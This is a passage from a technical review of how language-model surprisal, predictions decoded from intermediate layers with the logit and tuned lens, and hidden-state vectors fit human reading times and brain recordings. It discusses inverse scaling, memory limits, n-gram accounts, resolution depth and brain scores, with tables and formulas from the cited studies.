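A transformer can use every earlier token in its context window, while people soon forget the exact wording of what they have read. According to Oh and Linzen, when a passage occurs twice, models give the words of the second copy a probability of nearly one, while people guess them much less accurately and speed up less than they would if they remembered the passage word for word.

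To test whether this explains inverse scaling, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues deleted the earlier part of the input (*Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, 2022). In the most extreme condition, the model received only the word before the one it had to predict. The table gives the fit gain per data point for gaze durations in Dundee, multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Parameters | Whole sentence so far | One preceding word |
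|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 5.6 | 7.4 |

All four models fit reading times better with less context, and the two largest improved the most. With only one preceding word, the largest model fit almost as well as the smallest. Models also fit Japanese reading times better when they had only one preceding unit.

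This does not mean that readers use only one word of context. The longest context in this experiment was the current sentence, which supplied an average of 13 preceding words in Dundee. Kajikawa and colleagues also tried much longer contexts, which gave the best fit in most datasets. So a very short context may fit better only when compared with a medium one. Kuribayashi and colleagues (2022) also point out that deleting context makes a model less confident in general, and that reducing its confidence in another way might improve the fit as much.

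Long context explains only part of the larger models' advantage on rare words. Oh and colleagues (2024) restricted the Pythia models to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens. Surprisal on rare words rose more in the larger models, which shows that they had been using distant text more. But the larger models had also learned stronger associations between nearby words, which a limit on memory would not remove.

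An experiment that built forgetting into the models from the start had a more awkward result. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, trained small transformers with 14 million parameters on 10 or 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 2 to 5 or by 12. A transformer combines information from earlier tokens by giving each a weight, called its attention weight. In half of the models, the researchers multiplied this weight by a retention value that fell with distance:

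effective weight = attention weight × retention(distance)

The most recent tokens kept a retention value of 1, to imitate the brief sensory memory in which people hold the last few words. Each model with forgetting was paired with one without it that started from the same random weights and was trained on the same data in the same order, so any difference between the two was due to forgetting.

With a buffer of ten tokens, forgetting improved next-word prediction. The gain was small, about as large as the difference between two training runs, but it was consistent across pairs. The models with forgetting were also better at giving the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Forgetting raised accuracy on this test by 1.0 percentage points with 10 million words of training data and by 2.3 points with 100 million. Yet these models' surprisal fit reading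 times worse on both Natural Stories and Dundee, with both amounts of training data.

Neither of the usual explanations accounts for this. The models were trained on far fewer than two billion tokens. The extra errors did fall mostly on rare words, but the models did not systematically underpredict the time people took to read them, as they should have if forgetting had led to superhuman prediction. Two other groups had reported that a bias towards recent words improves the fit, but one tuned the bias on reading times, and the other used a different kind of bias that typically reaches much further back. For now, whether limited memory helps or hurts seems to depend on how it is built in.

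### Short word sequences

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times in ordinary text mostly reflect simple statistics about which words follow which. They start from the fact that the eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, and the brain needs at least 110 milliseconds to prepare the movement. When the brain starts preparing to leave a word, at most about 450 milliseconds have passed since the eyes landed on the word before. The N400 response to that earlier word is still under way, so the reader can hardly have worked that word's meaning fully into the sentence. A prediction from the last word or two needs only the identity of those words, which is available sooner.

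On this account, the fit peaks early in training because that is when a transformer's predictions are most like those of an n-gram model. Michaelov and Levy tested this on saved copies of Pythia, Open GPT-2 and Gemstone models. For each copy, they calculated how closely its surprisal correlated with two-word statistics and with reading times in Provo and GECO. Across copies, these two scores were strongly correlated with each other, at 0.88 to 0.99 depending on the model family, the corpus and the reading measure.

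These numbers are less decisive than they look. Both scores rise and then fall during training, and any two quantities that peak at about the same time will be strongly correlated. The correlations with reading times also don't control for word length or frequency. When the researchers used counts directly, word frequency did about as well as two-word statistics on most measures, so some of the apparent sensitivity to short sequences may be sensitivity to frequency. But the neural models at their best correlated slightly better with reading times than any of the raw counts did, so they must pick up something that the counts miss. Michaelov and Levy do not claim that people predict only from short sequences, and note that larger models do better on some other measures, including the N400.

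Brain imaging can help check the timing argument because it can record language processing without any eye movements. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity with a delay of several seconds. In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin and Schuler (2025) used the same 17 models as the original inverse-scaling study. In one dataset, 78 people listened to the Natural Stories in a scanner. In the other, a smaller group read short passages one sentence at a time. In both datasets, the fit of surprisal to activity in the brain's language areas declined significantly as model size increased.

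The eye-movement argument does not explain the result with recorded stories, because a listener cannot decide when to move on to the next word. The argument may still be true of reading, but inverse scaling seems to have at least one other cause. The fMRI evidence is weaker than the reading-time evidence, though. The trend was less regular, and in the reading dataset it was no longer significant when the researchers averaged over participants. The regressions also left out word frequency. The fMRI trend concerns only surprisal, and larger models have tended to do better when researchers predict fMRI data from the models' internal vectors.

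### Chinese and other languages

Nearly all of this evidence comes from English. Zhu, Xu and colleagues ran a similarly controlled study of Mandarin Chinese, *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026). They trained five models, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same 30 billion tokens and tested 40 saved copies of each on three eye-tracking corpora. Surprisal improved the prediction of reading times in all three, whereas two earlier studies had found no reliable effect. But the effect of model size depended on the corpus. The table gives the total fit gain late in training. These totals depend on the amount of data, so they can only be compared within a row.

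| Corpus | Text | Measure | 14 million | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN | detective novel | first fixation | 194 | 579 | 676 |
| GECO-CN | detective novel | total reading time | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| HKP | news reports | first fixation | 135 | 110 | 78 |
| HKP | news reports | total reading time | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| MECO | encyclopedic texts | first fixation | 42 | 40 | 14 |
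| MECO | encyclopedic texts | total reading time | 100 | 100 | 28 |

Larger models fit reading times better on the novel and worse on the encyclopedic texts. On the news reports, the largest model was the worst at predicting first fixations but middling at predicting total reading time. Its fit to total reading time peaked after about 2.5 billion training tokens, close to the turning point in English.

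The study also tested the n-gram explanation. In the news and encyclopedic corpora, the fit declined as the models' surprisal became less like that of an n-gram model. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's correlation with three-word statistics fell by 0.19 on both the novel and the news reports, but its fit gain fell by 24 to 41% on the news reports and by only 1 to 3% on the novel. Moving away from n-gram statistics is therefore not enough to make the fit worse. However, the n-gram counts came from Wikipedia, which may not represent the language of a detective novel well.

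Zhu and colleagues consider genre a possible explanation, since only one of their corpora is a story. Results from the English GECO corpus, which uses the same Christie novel, make this less likely. Oh and colleagues (2025) found inverse scaling on its gaze durations even in models with 28 to 162 million parameters, after a similar amount of training. The cause may instead be the language, the translation, the readers or the way the Chinese text, which has no spaces between words, was divided into words. No study has yet separated these possible causes.

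Results in other languages are mixed. In the Japanese data of Kuribayashi and colleagues (2022), a 335-million-parameter model fit gaze durations worse than one with 29 million parameters. De Varda and Marelli (2023) compared several languages and found that larger models predicted early eye-movement measures worse but late ones better. The Chinese news corpus shows a similar pattern, but the Chinese encyclopedic corpus does not. A study of Dutch used models with different training data, so the effect of size is hard to isolate. Inverse scaling is thus well established for English prose and transformers of a certain size, but it does not hold generally.

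### Instruction tuning

The models behind chatbots are trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, a stage called instruction tuning. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin compared tuned models with their untuned counterparts on Dundee and Natural Stories and found that tuning did not consistently make the models' expectations more like a reader's. It somewhat improved the fit of the Falcon models and tended to worsen that of LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) also reports no general improvement on Natural Stories. It found no significant effect of model size either, but it used a simple correlation with reading times instead of a regression with controls.

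Tuning usually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. On Dundee, it raised the perplexity of the smallest LLaMA-2 model from 76 to 153. If fit depended only on perplexity, the tuned models should have moved up the inverse-scaling line and fit reading times better. But in 32 of 34 comparisons they fell below the line, meaning they fit worse than their perplexity predicted. So making a model worse at prediction does not by itself make its predictions more like a reader's, because the fit also depends on which words become harder to predict.

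Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin also tried prompts. Prompts in line with the theory that readers often settle for a rough, good-enough analysis of a sentence improved the fit of the tuned models, but small untuned models without a prompt still fit better.

### Output probabilities and internal computation

Studies of inverse scaling compare human reading data with a single probability per word, which the model produces at the end of its computation. Researchers can change that probability while leaving the rest of the model as it is. A setting called the temperature divides all the model's scores by a constant just before softmax turns them into probabilities. At a temperature of 2, two candidates with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 end up with 0.75 and 0.25. Oh and Linzen cite evidence that raising the temperature improves the fit to human data. At least part of the mismatch can therefore disappear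 without any change in the model's internal states, which weakens the argument, sometimes made from inverse scaling, that large models process language in a less human way than small ones.

A poor fit to reading times also doesn't necessarily mean that a model processes text less like a person does. When Thamma and Heilbron added forgetting to make one part of a model's internal computation more like human memory, its output fit reading times worse. A poor fit at the output is good evidence that the model expects some words, especially rare ones, more strongly than readers do. It doesn't show whether the difference arises in how the model combines the words of a sentence, in the facts it has stored or in the last step from scores to probabilities. The final output may also be the wrong place to look. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* reports that the disadvantage of larger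 models can disappear or reverse when one takes the predictions from earlier layers.

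## Predictions read from intermediate layers

A transformer outputs its next-token distribution only after the last layer, but its internal state has the same format after every layer. Researchers can therefore convert an earlier state into a next-token distribution, take the surprisal of the word that came next, and use it in the usual regression to predict reading times. This gives each word one surprisal value per layer. If a large model's middle layers fit reading times better than its output does, inverse scaling may come from the last layers alone.

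### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the simpler of the two methods, the logit lens, in 2020. It applies the model's own final step to an earlier state:

*p*ᵢ = softmax(*W* × norm(*h*ᵢ))

Here *h*ᵢ is the state after layer *i*, norm is the rescaling the model applies after its last layer, and *W* is the matrix that turns the rescaled state into one score per token. Each layer only adds an update to the state, so *p*ᵢ is what the model would output if the layers after *i* added nothing. Suppose "was" has a probability of 0.001 after "The hiker found the dog" when decoded from layer 4, and 0.01 in the final output. Its surprisal is then 10 bits at layer 4 and 6.6 bits at the output.

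Training never requires the early states to be readable in this way, and they may hold information in a form that *W* does not pick up. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, adds a correction for each layer:

*p*ᵢ = softmax(*W* × norm(*h*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ*h*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ))

The matrix *A*ᵢ and the vector *b*ᵢ are learned from ordinary text, without human data, to bring *p*ᵢ as close as possible to the model's final output. However, a correction trained to imitate the output may recover information from a state before the model has used it. Riccio and Maturo also note that the latest version of the tuned-lens paper describes the publicly released lenses, which they and others used, as severely undertrained.

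A middle layer can give a word a higher or lower probability than the output does, so its prediction is not just a less certain version of the final one. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (Hayakawa and Saggion, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and a text containing the words "sleep also improves concentration". When decoded from layer 46 with the logit lens, "sleep" had a surprisal of 13.0, compared with 1.3 at the output. "Also" had a surprisal of 0.02 at layer 46 and 1.5 at the output.

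### Which layers fit best

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi and colleagues applied the logit lens to 30 models (21 in an earlier version of the study) from the GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The models had 14 million to 72 billion parameters and 6 to 80 layers. A tuned lens was also available for 14 of them. The human data came from 17 combinations of a text and a measure (self-paced reading time, gaze duration, Maze time or N400 amplitude).

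For each layer, they measured how much adding its surprisal for the current word improved a regression that already contained word length, word frequency and the layer's surprisal for the two preceding words. The table gives some of the fit gains with the logit lens, averaged over models within each fifth of the layers. The gains are in thousandths of a nat per word and are comparable only within a row. The filler sentences separated the sentences of interest in a planned experiment.

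| Text | Measure | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee | gaze duration | 14.1 | 14.8 | 14.9 | 13.4 | 9.8 |
| Natural Stories | self-paced reading | 9.9 | 9.8 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Natural Stories | Maze | 1.2 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 12.1 | 23.8 |
| UCL | self-paced reading | 22.9 | 22.2 | 19.3 | 11.5 | 4.8 |
| UCL | gaze duration | 22.1 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 15.8 | 6.5 |
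| UCL | N400 | 56.9 | 38.0 | 22.8 | 16.1 | 22.6 |
| Filler sentences | gaze duration | 6.7 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 10.4 |
| Filler sentences | Maze | 5.4 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 22.0 | 60.9 |

The last layers fit gaze durations worst on Dundee and UCL, and self-paced reading times worst on Natural Stories and UCL. The contrast between tasks is clearest on Natural Stories, where the fit to self-paced reading times falls by almost three quarters from the first fifth of the layers to the last, while the fit to Maze times increases twentyfold. The text is the same, so the difference must come from the task or the participants. But early layers do not always fit gaze durations best, because on the filler sentences the last fifth of the layers does.

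An earlier version of the paper by Kuribayashi and colleagues reported a fall from 23.6 to 7.1 for self-paced reading on Natural Stories and a rise from 1.6 to 31.8 for Maze. The published version includes more models and uses a corrected release of the corpus, which fixes a one-word misalignment in the self-paced reading times. This correction probably explains most of the change for self-paced reading. The tuned lens was applied to the same 14 models in both versions, but the self-paced reading gain in the first fifth fell from 16.9 to 8.9, while the values for Maze and for other corpora stayed the same. The trend has the same direction in both versions, but the data error had a large effect on its size.

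Kuribayashi and colleagues compared the errors of the best internal layer with those of the last layer on Dundee. The internal layer's improvement was larger for long and infrequent words. Large models predict these words too well at the output, so the result agrees with the explanation that attributes inverse scaling to word frequency.

### Large models at their best layer

When each model is represented by its best layer instead of its last, the size trend reverses, and the correlation between model size and fit gain is positive on average across the 34 combinations of human data and lens. Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that large models contain smaller, more humanlike ones. Larger models still fit worse in one case, Maze on Natural Stories. The layers that fit Maze times best are near the output, so switching to an internal layer cannot help much.

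The reversal is also less complete outside English. In a test of a family of multilingual models on gaze durations in ten languages from MECO, choosing the best layer weakened inverse scaling in every language but made the trend positive in only four. In German, the trend became positive when the researchers used three models trained specifically for German.

Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer using the same data on which they reported its fit, which can inflate the result. This favours large models, because choosing the best of 80 layers gives more chances of a good fit than choosing the best of 6. But chance cannot account for much of the effect in a large corpus. A meaningless predictor improves the fit to the data used for estimation by about 1/(2*n*) per word, where *n* is the number of words. For the 50,000 words of Dundee, this is 0.01 thousandths, compared with a gain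 of about 14 thousandths.

In models with at least a billion parameters, predictions from about 80% of internal layers typically fit reading times better than those from the best final layer in the same family. The share was lower for some models on the Dundee corpus, including 10% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and zero for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

Hayakawa and Saggion tested the choice of layer on new texts. They used gaze durations from second-language readers of 12 English texts, and 12 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They chose the best internal layer on 11 texts, used it to predict gaze durations on the remaining one, and repeated this for every text and for two groups of readers. The chosen layer had a smaller average error than the final layer in 21 of 24 cases. The largest improvement reduced the error from about 8.9% to 8.7%, while a regression without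 surprisal had an error of 9.0%.

So the advantage of internal layers is not an artefact of selection, but it makes little difference to the predicted reading times. In the sentence about sleep, the surprisal of "improves" was 8.9 at layer 46 and 1.6 at the output. Both regressions predicted a gaze duration of about 354 milliseconds, while the observed duration was about 279 milliseconds.

### Early layers and pairs of words

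Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers fit human reading data better because they make limited use of context, as readers do because of limited memory. They used the tuned lens to compare each layer's surprisal with bigram surprisal, which uses only the preceding word as context, and with the output surprisal of the largest OPT model. Surprisal from deeper layers correlated less with bigram surprisal and more with the large model's output surprisal.

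Michaelov and Levy's n-gram hypothesis is a simpler explanation. If reading times in ordinary text mainly reflect which words tend to follow which, an early layer will fit them well just because its predictions are close to those of a table of word pairs. When Michaelov and Levy used counts directly, the correlation with reading times in Provo fell with each step from two-word to five-word sequences. For single words and pairs, counting over much larger collections of text did not weaken the correlation and may have improved it slightly. Taking longer sequences into account therefore seems to worsen the fit, whereas better statistics do not always do so.

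If an early layer fits reading times only because it resembles a table of word pairs, its fit is not evidence that the model and the reader go through similar steps. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* controlled for word frequency in its regressions but not for bigram surprisal, so they cannot show how much of the early-layer advantage would remain after controlling for bigram surprisal.

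### Do layers correspond to processing time?

Kuribayashi and colleagues also propose that fast measures such as gaze duration should match early layers, and slower ones such as the N400 and Maze times should match later layers.

To test this, they fitted a regression to 23,154 fit gains, one for each combination of dataset, model, layer and lens. From the first layer to the last, the estimated gain falls by 11.0 thousandths for gaze durations and by 7.6 for self-paced reading. It rises by 2.4 for the N400 and by 51.7 for Maze. The differences between the measures are highly significant, but the test overstates the certainty because it treats neighbouring layers of one model as separate evidence. Most of the contrast comes from Maze, and the trend for the N400 is slight.

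Many of the N400 datasets contain only the last word of each sentence, where readers may do extra work to wrap the sentence up. When Kuribayashi and colleagues restricted all measures to words at the end of a sentence or clause, the N400 and Maze data still aligned with later layers than gaze durations did, but the slope for self-paced reading changed from negative to slightly positive.

The best-fitting layers also differ across the N400 datasets. With the logit lens, five of the eight datasets fit best in the last two fifths of the layers, one in the middle and two in the first fifth. In the UCL data, the same brain responses seem to match the earliest or the latest layers depending on which lens the researcher uses to decode the states. With the logit lens, the gain is highest in the first fifth of the layers (56.9) and much lower in the last (22.6). With the tuned lens, it rises from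 11.3 in the first fifth to 37.1 in the last.

The ZuCo corpus should allow the most direct comparison because it recorded eye movements and EEG from the same people at the same time. In this corpus, the fit to gaze durations peaks in early layers and the fit to the N400 peaks in later ones. But with the logit lens, the gain for the N400 never exceeds 0.18 thousandths. A meaningless predictor would be expected to gain 0.08 thousandths in a corpus of about 6,600 words, so the location of the N400 peak means little.

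Other measures from the UCL corpus contradict the pattern. The P600 comes later than the N400, and second-pass gaze duration is the time spent on a word when the eyes return to it, so both should match late layers. But with the logit lens, the gain for the P600 falls from 69 in the first fifth of the layers to 10 in the last fifth, and the gain for second-pass gaze duration falls from 228 to 21. Kuribayashi and colleagues acknowledge that their finding seems to hold only for the four measures they mainly studied. They also question whether the timing of these measures reflects how long people take to process a word, since some of the delay in EEG may be technical. In later work by the same group, deeper layers did better on syntactically difficult sentences, which suggests that the type of sentence also matters.

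Hayakawa and Saggion looked for a similar pattern in second-language readers. They summarised where in a model the fit is concentrated with a weighted average of the layer numbers:

predictive depth = (sum over layers of *k* × ΔLLₖ) ÷ (*N* × sum over layers of ΔLLₖ)

Here *k* is the layer number, *N* is the total number of layers, and ΔLLₖ is the gain in fit with surprisal from layer *k*. A value near 0 means the early layers fit best, and a value near 1 means the late layers do. The readers had 21 different native languages. Hayakawa and Saggion compared the quarter of readers who scored highest on a vocabulary test (276 people) with the quarter who scored lowest (228).

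For gaze duration, predictive depth was greater for the readers with smaller vocabularies in 10 of the 12 models, possibly because people who find word recognition harder rely on context sooner. But the average difference was only 0.024, about two layers in an 80-layer model, and two Gemma models account for more than half of it. For total reading time, the difference was close to zero (0.003).

Total reading time had a greater predictive depth than gaze duration in all 12 models for the group with larger vocabularies, by 0.050 on average, and in 10 models for the other group. Total reading time includes later returns to the word, so this result supports a match between late layers and slower processing. But the UCL data from native speakers show the opposite, with the gain for total reading time falling from 201 in the first fifth of the layers to 20 in the last, much more steeply than the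 gain for gaze duration.

The contrast between Maze and self-paced reading may have more to do with context than with time. Later layers use more context, and the Maze task requires people to use more context than self-paced reading does. This would explain the Natural Stories result even if layer depth does not correspond to processing time, but it would not explain why the earliest layers fit rereading times best in the UCL corpus.

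### Resolution depth

Studies that choose one layer for a whole dataset ignore differences between words. A model may settle its prediction of one word in the first few layers and keep changing its prediction of another until the end. Riccio and Maturo asked whether people take longer over words that the model resolves late. For each word, they computed the surprisal *s*ᵢ at every layer with the tuned lens, starting with *s*₀ before the first layer and ending with *s*_L at the output. They call the average position of the changes the word's resolution depth:

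*D* = (sum of *v*ᵢ × |*s*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ₋₁|) ÷ (sum of |*s*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ₋₁|), with *v*ᵢ = (*i* − ½) ÷ *L*

*L* is the number of layers, and *v*ᵢ is the midpoint of layer *i* on a scale from 0 to 1. In a model with four layers, the midpoints are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Here are two invented words, with surprisal in bits:

| | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | Output | *D* |
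|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved early | 12 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.19 |
| Resolved late | 12 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 4 | 0.75 |

For the early word, the changes are 6, 2, 0 and 0, so *D* is (0.125 × 6 + 0.375 × 2) ÷ 8, or about 0.19. For the late word, they are 0, 1, 2 and 5, so *D* is (0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 2 + 0.875 × 5) ÷ 8, or 0.75. Both words start at 12 bits and end at 4, so a regression that uses only the output surprisal treats them the same. Real words differ less than these two. The median *D* was between 0.38 and 0.50, depending on the model.

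Riccio and Maturo tested ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models on eight English corpora totaling 81,957 words. Their controls were stricter than those of the earlier layer studies. Before adding *D*, they included bigram surprisal, output surprisal and entropy, the total amount of change across layers, and surprisal from the best internal layer, which they chose without using the test data. They measured fit on texts not used for estimation, and their main eye-tracking measure was go-past time.

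Adding *D* for the current and preceding words improved the fit by 0.26 millinats (thousandths of a nat) per word (95% interval 0.10 to 0.40), or about 0.05% of the remaining variance. Adding output surprisal to a simpler baseline improved the fit by 12.05 millinats, about 46 times as much. When Riccio and Maturo added *D* separately for each word, the gain from the preceding word (0.17) was larger than the gain from the current one (0.09), so much of the slowdown is spillover. In GPT-2 on OneStop, where the effect was clear, a one-standard-deviation increase in a word's *D* was associated with a go-past time 0.6 to 1.3% longer on that word and 1.1 to 1.6% longer on the next.

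They used two controls to check that the gain came from the order of the trained layers. First, they shuffled the layers before the output and recomputed *D*, and the gain disappeared (−0.016). Second, they tested four networks with untrained weights, which also showed no gain (−0.03). The second control is weaker than it looks, because tuned lenses exist only for trained models and the comparison had to use the logit lens. With that lens, the gain in trained models was 0.22, but it fell to 0.01 without the step between the input embedding and the first layer. The evidence for an effect of the later layers therefore depends on the tuned lens.

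The result also varies a great deal between corpora. The gains below are averages over the ten models.

| Corpus | Words analysed | Gain from *D* (millinats per word) |
|---|---|---|
| GECO | 33,624 | 0.08 |
| OneStop | 25,359 | 0.51 |
| Natural Stories | 9,237 | 0.55 |
| ZuCo | 4,711 | 0.30 |
| UCL, self-paced reading | 3,874 | 0.36 |
| Provo | 2,115 | −0.12 |
| MECO | 1,732 | −0.20 |
| UCL, eye tracking | 1,305 | −1.30 |

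The losses on the three smallest corpora are not evidence against the effect, because estimating two extra coefficients from little data makes predictions for new texts worse, and shuffled *D* produced losses about as large there. GECO is harder to explain, since it is the largest corpus and shows almost no gain. The results also differ between model families. GPT-2 gained on OneStop but lost on Natural Stories, while most of the Pythia models gained clearly on Natural Stories and little on OneStop.

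If the eight corpora are treated as a sample of all possible corpora, the average gain is 0.07, which is not significant, and the gain on a new corpus could plausibly be anywhere between −0.93 and 1.07. *D* outperforms shuffled *D*, which has the same number of coefficients, in seven of the eight corpora, and its average advantage of 0.23 is significant. So the order of the layers seems to carry some information about reading times, but too little to improve predictions reliably on a new corpus.

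Among words with the same final surprisal, those that models resolve late tend to be short and frequent. In OneStop, they were often words such as "and", "in" and "to", which begin a new phrase. Controlling for such function words did not reduce the gain, and "the" was common among both early and late words, so *D* also distinguishes between uses of the same word. Riccio and Maturo suggest that models resolve a word late when the neighbouring words allow several options and the wider context decides between them.

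*D* may predict reading times for either of two reasons. Readers may need more time for words whose prediction takes more computation, which would be a similarity in processing. Or the reader's probability for a word may differ from the model's at every layer, and the path across layers helps to estimate it. An average of surprisal over all layers, which doesn't depend on the order of the internal layers, gained 0.14 by itself. Adding *D* to this average gained a further 0.10, which was not significant. The second explanation therefore remains open, and it would not require the model and the reader to share any processing steps. Riccio and Maturo propose experiments that vary how much computation a prediction needs while keeping its probability fixed.

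### Changes of mind in other tasks

*Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) examines how predictions change across layers in six tasks other than reading for comprehension: recalling capital cities, recognising them, sorting animals into categories, resolving gender cues, judging syllogisms and recognising objects in distorted images. It covers 18 language models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, and two vision models.

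Many of the questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is larger and better known. Hu and colleagues used the logit lens to get the log-probabilities of both answers at each layer, then subtracted the wrong answer's from the right answer's. The difference is negative when the wrong answer is more probable. They recorded how negative it became before the model switched to the right answer, and the layer from which the right answer stayed more probable.

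When a question about capitals had a tempting wrong answer, a model with 13 billion parameters typically favoured the wrong city in its middle layers and the right one in later layers. The smallest GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, and the largest Llama model favoured the right one throughout. In the gender and syllogism tasks, however, a tempting wrong answer did not produce larger shifts in the models' preferences across layers.

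Hu and colleagues then compared the models with people's accuracy, response times, typing and mouse movements in every task except the one on gender, which had no human data. Adding measures that tracked the prediction across layers often improved a regression that already contained several measures of the final output. These measures also often improved on those from a single middle layer. But many combinations of model, measure and task explained almost none of the variation between questions, and some tasks were small. The capitals task had 42 questions, and the animal task had 19 animals. Larger models predicted human responses better for syllogisms but worse for animal categories.

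Riccio and Maturo tried similar measures on reading times. The average over all layers improved the fit, but neither the layer with the largest drop in surprisal nor the layer from which the model's top prediction stays the same did. The point at which a model's answer stops changing may be more informative for tasks in which people also have to choose an answer, unlike ordinary reading.

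## Predicting reading times from hidden-state vectors

A lens reduces each layer's state to one surprisal value per word. In mGPT, the multilingual model from the eleven-language study, that state is a vector of 2,048 numbers, so the lens discards nearly all of it. The alternative is to skip the decoding and give the whole vector to the regression:

time(*t*) = baseline(*t*) + *w*₁*h*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*h*₂(*t*) + … + *w*_D*h*_D(*t*)

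Here *h*₁ to *h*_D are the numbers in the hidden state at word *t*, and the regression estimates a weight *w* for each from the human data.

With so many weights, a regression can fit almost anything. If the predictors are pure noise, *D* of them will still explain about *D*/*N* of the variance in the *N* reading times used to estimate the weights. The Provo corpus has 2,745 words, so 2,048 random numbers per word would seem to explain three quarters of the variance and would be useless for any other text. Researchers therefore measure the fit on held-out words. They also use regularisation, which penalises large weights. Ridge regression, for example, minimises

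sum of squared errors + *λ* × sum of squared weights

where a larger *λ* keeps the weights smaller. Another version, LASSO, penalises the absolute values of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.

### Vectors and surprisal in five languages

In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) compared surprisal with the vectors from each of mGPT's 24 layers as predictors of reading times. They used Provo and five languages from MECO, chose the type and strength of regularisation on a few documents that they then set aside, and tested the regressions on held-out words. The table shows how much, in square milliseconds, each predictor reduced the mean squared error of a baseline with standard controls. The vector columns give the result for the best layer, with the layer number in brackets. Values are comparable only within one text and one measure.

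| Text | First fixation: surprisal | First fixation: vector | Gaze duration: surprisal | Gaze duration: vector | Total time: surprisal | Total time: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provo (English) | 2.3 | 17.9 (2) | 40.0 | 57.2 (2) | 291 | 198 (2) |
| MECO English | 11.1 | 27.7 (2) | 51.0 | 139.9 (5) | 605 | 915 (3) |
| MECO Greek | 3.8 | 4.7 (2) | 275.8 | 158.9 (24) | 1,080 | 914 (24) |
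| MECO Hebrew | 5.0 | 18.3 (2) | 51.0 | 21.0 (1) | 622 | 1,432 (2) |
| MECO Russian | 18.7 | 21.9 (5) | 88.7 | 3.6 (2) | 620 | 438 (24) |
| MECO Turkish | 2.6 | −3.7 (2) | 186.9 | −14.1 (24) | 1,643 | 973 (3) |

In English, early-layer vectors predicted first fixations and gaze durations better than surprisal did. In the other four languages, surprisal was better for gaze duration, and the vectors were clearly better for first fixations only in Hebrew. Surprisal predicted total reading time better in four of the six texts, even though it is a single number, while the vectors have 2,048 dimensions and were represented by the best of 24 layers. Adding surprisal to the vectors often reduced the error further, but no combination was significantly better than surprisal alone.

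Tsipidi and colleagues suggest that early layers correspond to early stages of reading and later layers to later stages. Their English results give this little support, because the best layers for total reading time (2 and 3) are as early as those for first fixations. The best layer also changed with the method. When they analysed individual readers and compressed each vector to 25 numbers, the best layer for first fixations in MECO English moved from 2 to 12. When they decoded the same model with the logit lens, surprisal from the last layers mostly fit best.

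A simpler explanation for the early layers' success is that their vectors encode the word's identity. Surprisal depends on the model's prediction before it receives the word, whereas the vector is computed afterward. In an early layer, this vector is still close to the word's input vector, so a regression can use it to fit word-level effects that the controls capture only roughly, such as a nonlinear effect of frequency.

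To check for chance associations, Tsipidi and colleagues shuffled the reading times in the training data. With mGPT, the vectors always predicted better when the regression used the real times. But with GPT-2 on Provo, the vectors reduced the error for first fixations by 22.6 compared with a baseline also fitted to shuffled times, more than the 10.1 reduction with real times. Shuffled times contain no information about which words people read slowly, so this gain must come from the regression procedure, perhaps from differences in regularisation. Shuffling also cannot show whether the model's training matters. Testing that requires vectors from an untrained network, but the researchers did not have the computing resources to run this control.

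### Brain scores and the optimistic reading

The most influential case for reading vector fits as a sign of humanlike processing came from brain data. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, tested 43 models on two fMRI datasets and one dataset recorded with electrodes on the surface of the brain. They used a regression from the model's vectors to predict responses to held-out text, and then calculated a brain score:

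brain score = correlation between predicted and actual responses ÷ estimated ceiling

The ceiling is the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, scored close to 100% on two of the three datasets. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44), and their last-layer vectors tended to better predict self-paced reading times on Natural Stories (0.67). Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction, and that AI research was converging on designs that capture key aspects of human language processing.

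The highest ceiling in the three datasets was a correlation of 0.32, so a score of 100% corresponds to at most about 10% of the variance in the recorded responses.

In the same study, an untrained GPT-2 XL with random weights still had an average brain score of about 51%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning to predict words makes a model brain-like. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as a sign that the transformer design itself is brain-like. To test whether the large number of predictors explained the score, they replaced the network with a random vector of the same size for each word. These vectors scored below 15% on average, so size alone did not explain the result.

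### Untrained networks as a control

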